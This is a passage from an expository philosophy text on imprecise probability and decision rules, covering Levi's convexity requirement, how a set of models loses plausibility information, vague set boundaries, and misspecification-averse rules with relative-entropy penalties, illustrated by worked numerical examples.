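The example with H at 0.6 also illustrates a dispute between Levi and Seidenfeld. Suppose the agent has consulted two experts, who put p at 0.25 and 0.75. Neither expert would choose H from this menu. Under E-admissibility, the agent may choose H only if the set also contains some values between 0.25 and 0.75, as it must if model sets have to be convex.

Levi requires convexity because he thinks that someone who suspends judgement between two probabilities should also leave open the compromises between them. *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* describes the convex set as containing all the permissible resolutions of a conflict among probability functions. Levi extends this to groups. Seidenfeld explains in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* that a neutral group agent takes all the members' probability functions together with their weighted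 averages, and treats the members' utility functions in the same way. Levi can then hold individuals and groups to the same standard of rationality.

Levi's *cross product rule* lets an agent combine any permissible probability function with any permissible utility function. He defended it by appealing to unanimity, the idea that a group should keep the preferences its members share. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish questioned this defence in 1989, and Levi responded in *Value Commitments, Value Conflict, and the Separability of Belief and Value* (1999).

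A small example shows why unanimity causes trouble. Ann and Ben are considering a ticket that gives them a holiday if E happens and nothing otherwise. On a scale where the best available prize is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0:

| | Probability of E | Utility of the holiday | Value of the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

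Both Ann and Ben prefer a 20% chance of the best prize to the ticket, but someone with their average probability and average utility would prefer the ticket. Adding averages to the group's sets thus removes a preference that both members hold.

The problem disappears if Ann and Ben agree about the utilities. They then disagree only about probabilities, and expected utility is linear in those, so any preference they share also holds for every average of their probabilities. Schervish and colleagues, including both Levi and Seidenfeld, assume fixed utilities for this reason and describe convexity as uncontroversial in that setting.

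A defender of Levi can also deny that the shared preference is worth keeping. Ann rejects the ticket because she wouldn't enjoy the holiday, and Ben rejects it because he doesn't expect to get the holiday. If each takes the other's view seriously, both reasons become doubtful, and their shared conclusion no longer has any support.

Under E-admissibility, making the set of models convex by adding their averages can change which actions are admissible, even when utilities are fixed. The two experts in the first example agree about the payoffs and agree that H is not the best choice, but they disagree about which action is best. Since they share no preference for one particular action over H, a group that respects every shared preference can still choose H. Someone who thinks the group should also respect their agreement that H is not best must reject adding the averages. De Bock derives E-admissibility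 from axioms without requiring the set to be convex or closed, so the axioms don't settle whether to include the averages.

The case for requiring a convex set of probabilities, one that includes every weighted average of its members, is strong when the models are rival claims about objective chance and the agent has no basis for weighting them. For example, an agent may be certain that a coin isn't fair and think that its chance of landing heads is either 0.25 or 0.75. If the agent gives the two equal weight, the agent's own probability for heads is 0.5. An agent who can't rule out any weighting should therefore keep every probability from 0.25 to 0.75 for use in decisions, while still believing that the coin isn't fair. The case for convexity is weaker when an agent has a reason to act only on opinions that some expert actually holds.

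### Lost information about plausibility

A set also leaves out differences in plausibility among its members. Suppose two agents each have a range for p from 0.25 to 0.75. The first includes values below 0.4 only because of one old survey, while the second has equally good evidence for every part of the range. Maximality permits both to choose a sure 0.4 over F, since F is worth less than 0.4 on some models. Any rule that uses only the set must treat the two agents alike, even though the first has more reason to take F.

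If the first agent can say how much less it trusts the low values, it can weight the models or rank them by confidence. The second agent has no such comparison. Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, says that an agent may refuse to give a definite probability because of "a very clear and cool judgement" about the evidence.

A forecaster might give a 10% to 40% chance of heavy rain because some considerations favour the lower figure and others the higher. To settle on 25%, the forecaster would have to think the considerations balance exactly. Equal weights are easier to defend for a coin of unknown bias, because the possible biases form a natural scale on which to spread the weight. A forecaster comparing different kinds of evidence seldom has such a scale.

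A set also doesn't record why the agent has a range. Suppose an agent gives a 30% chance of rain in the morning and a 40% chance of rain in the afternoon. The laws of probability imply that the chance of rain that day is between 40% and 70%. The statistician Bruno de Finetti, a strict Bayesian in Levi's sense, would have thought the agent still had to work out a single probability within this range. Levi thought the agent's probability may instead be indeterminate.

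Seidenfeld shows how choices could distinguish an agent committed to a single probability from one whose probabilities are indeterminate. Suppose an agent can buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and regards both buying and refusing as permissible at a price of 0.55. If the agent is committed to a single probability of rain, it must be 0.55, so the agent has to buy the ticket at 0.45. An agent with indeterminate probabilities may regard both options as permissible at both prices. Both agents start with the same range of probabilities, so an adviser who sees only the range can't tell whether E-admissibility is the right rule for them or permits too many options.

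### Where the set ends

The edge of a set is hard to justify, and this matters more under some rules than others. Suppose the choice is between F and a sure 0.245. If the range starts at 0.25, every rule considered here except maximin requires F. If it starts at 0.24, Γ-maximin requires the sure payment, even though F might be worth 0.75, while maximality and E-admissibility permit either action. A small error about the edge can therefore lead a Γ-maximin agent to give up a much better action that the other two rules would still permit.

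In larger menus, E-admissibility may not depend on the endpoints of the range. With F and G on the menu, the lowest sure payment that E-admissibility keeps is 0.5 whether the range starts at 0.2 or 0.3, so an agent who is unsure which starting point is right doesn't need to decide.

The agent may also find several ranges equally defensible, such as 0.45 to 0.65 and 0.42 to 0.66. In the earlier bet, which wins 1 if E occurs and loses 1 otherwise, maximality requires betting when the bonus exceeds 0.1 under the first range and 0.16 under the second. If the bonus is 0.12, the agent can't say whether the bet is required or optional. Combining the ranges gives 0.42 to 0.66, which also has exact endpoints.

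An agent in this position can still say that a bonus of 0.05 leaves the bet optional and that a bonus of 0.2 makes it compulsory, so it need not give up on probabilities, as some critics think it might as well do. Many useful words are vague in the same way. People disagree about whether some men are tall, but not about most men. The vagueness affects only the cases in the middle, and even there the question is whether an action is required or merely permitted.

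Sometimes an agent's obligations depend on exactly where the set of models ends. Mogensen's donor is free to choose Make-A-Wish only if at least one model in the set favours it over bed nets. A slightly narrower set could exclude every such model, and the donor would then have to choose bed nets. In such a case, an agent who doesn't know where the set ends can't tell whether it has an obligation.

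### When none of the models is true

The agent may also suspect that every model in the set is wrong. Hydrologists simplify rivers to model them, and five flood models may all omit the same process. If so, a flood wall could outperform the alternatives in all five models and still be a bad choice. Statisticians call this problem *misspecification*. One of them, George Box, accepted that all models are wrong and advised scientists to worry about the important errors.

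Making the set wider helps, but an agent who adds every probability function is left with maximin. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, propose a more gradual solution. They call the models that the agent has substantive reasons to consider *structured*, and all other probability functions *unstructured*. An unstructured function has no scientific backing and serves only to test how badly an action could do if the structured models were wrong. The score of action A is

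the lowest value of EUₚ(A) + C(p, M) for any probability function p,

where C(p, M) is a penalty. The penalty is zero for models in the set M and positive for every other function, so functions further from the set have less influence on the score. This is a variational rule of the kind described earlier, with the penalties tied to the agent's models. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues describe the unstructured functions as a "protective belt" around the structured ones.

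In the most tractable version, the penalty is λ times the *relative entropy* between p and the nearest model q, a standard measure of how far apart two probability functions are. For two states it is

R(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

A smaller λ makes distant functions less costly and so expresses more fear of misspecification. With structured models from 0.25 to 0.75, F's score changes as follows:

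| λ | Value of p that gives the lowest total | F's score | Choice between F and a sure 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.25 | 0.25 | F |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.232 | F |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.172 | sure 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.122 | sure 0.2 |

When λ is infinite, the rule is Γ-maximin. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues therefore describe a Γ-maximin agent as neutral about misspecification. The agent may know that all its models are approximations, but this doesn't affect its choices. At λ = 1, the agent chooses a sure 0.2 over F, although F is worth at least 0.25 on every structured model. An agent who fears misspecification must therefore be willing to give up unanimous dominance over the models it started with. This is reasonable if the agent doesn't trust those models, but it removes the one comparison on which the elimination rules and Γ-maximin agree.

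The agent's fear also has more effect when the stakes are higher. At λ = 1, halving every payoff lowers F's score to about 0.104, which is better than the halved sure payment of 0.1. So the agent, who takes the sure payment at full stakes, switches to the bet at half stakes. Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence axiom forbids this reversal, because halving the payoffs amounts to mixing each action equally with a sure 0. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that any agent sensitive to misspecification has to satisfy a weaker axiom instead.

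Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reach their rule in two steps. First, the agent works out the score each action would have if the set contained only one structured model, and does this for each structured model in turn. One action dominates another if its score is at least as high for every structured model. At λ = 1, F's score runs from 0.172 to 0.643, so neither F nor the sure 0.2 dominates the other. F still dominates F′, because taking 0.05 off every payoff also takes 0.05 off every score. The second step adds caution by having the agent take a sure payment over an uncertain action unless the uncertain action dominates it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues add this step because the agent eventually has to choose. An agent who prefers maximality could stop after the first step and regard both F and the sure 0.2 as permissible.

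Their theory also gives Levi some support on convexity. Even if the agent's list of structured models isn't convex, they give a special status to averages of those models, which they call "hybrid" models. They regard a hybrid as more than a device for testing the consequences of error, because it is made from models the agent has reason to take seriously.

The protective belt requires the agent to choose λ, and someone who can't justify the edge of a set will find it hard to justify λ = 1 rather than 2. But because the penalty is gradual, a small change in λ causes only a small change in an action's score. Relative entropy may also be a poor guide to how models go wrong. It depends only on the probabilities, so it can't reflect an engineer's suspicion that all five flood models err in the same direction because they omit the same process.

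Relative entropy also gives an infinite penalty to any probability distribution that assigns a positive probability to an event that has zero probability under the nearest model. If all five flood models give zero probability to the failure of an upstream dam, that failure can't affect the score, however much the engineers fear misspecification. They can fix this by giving the failure a small probability in at least one model, but only if somebody has thought of that possibility.
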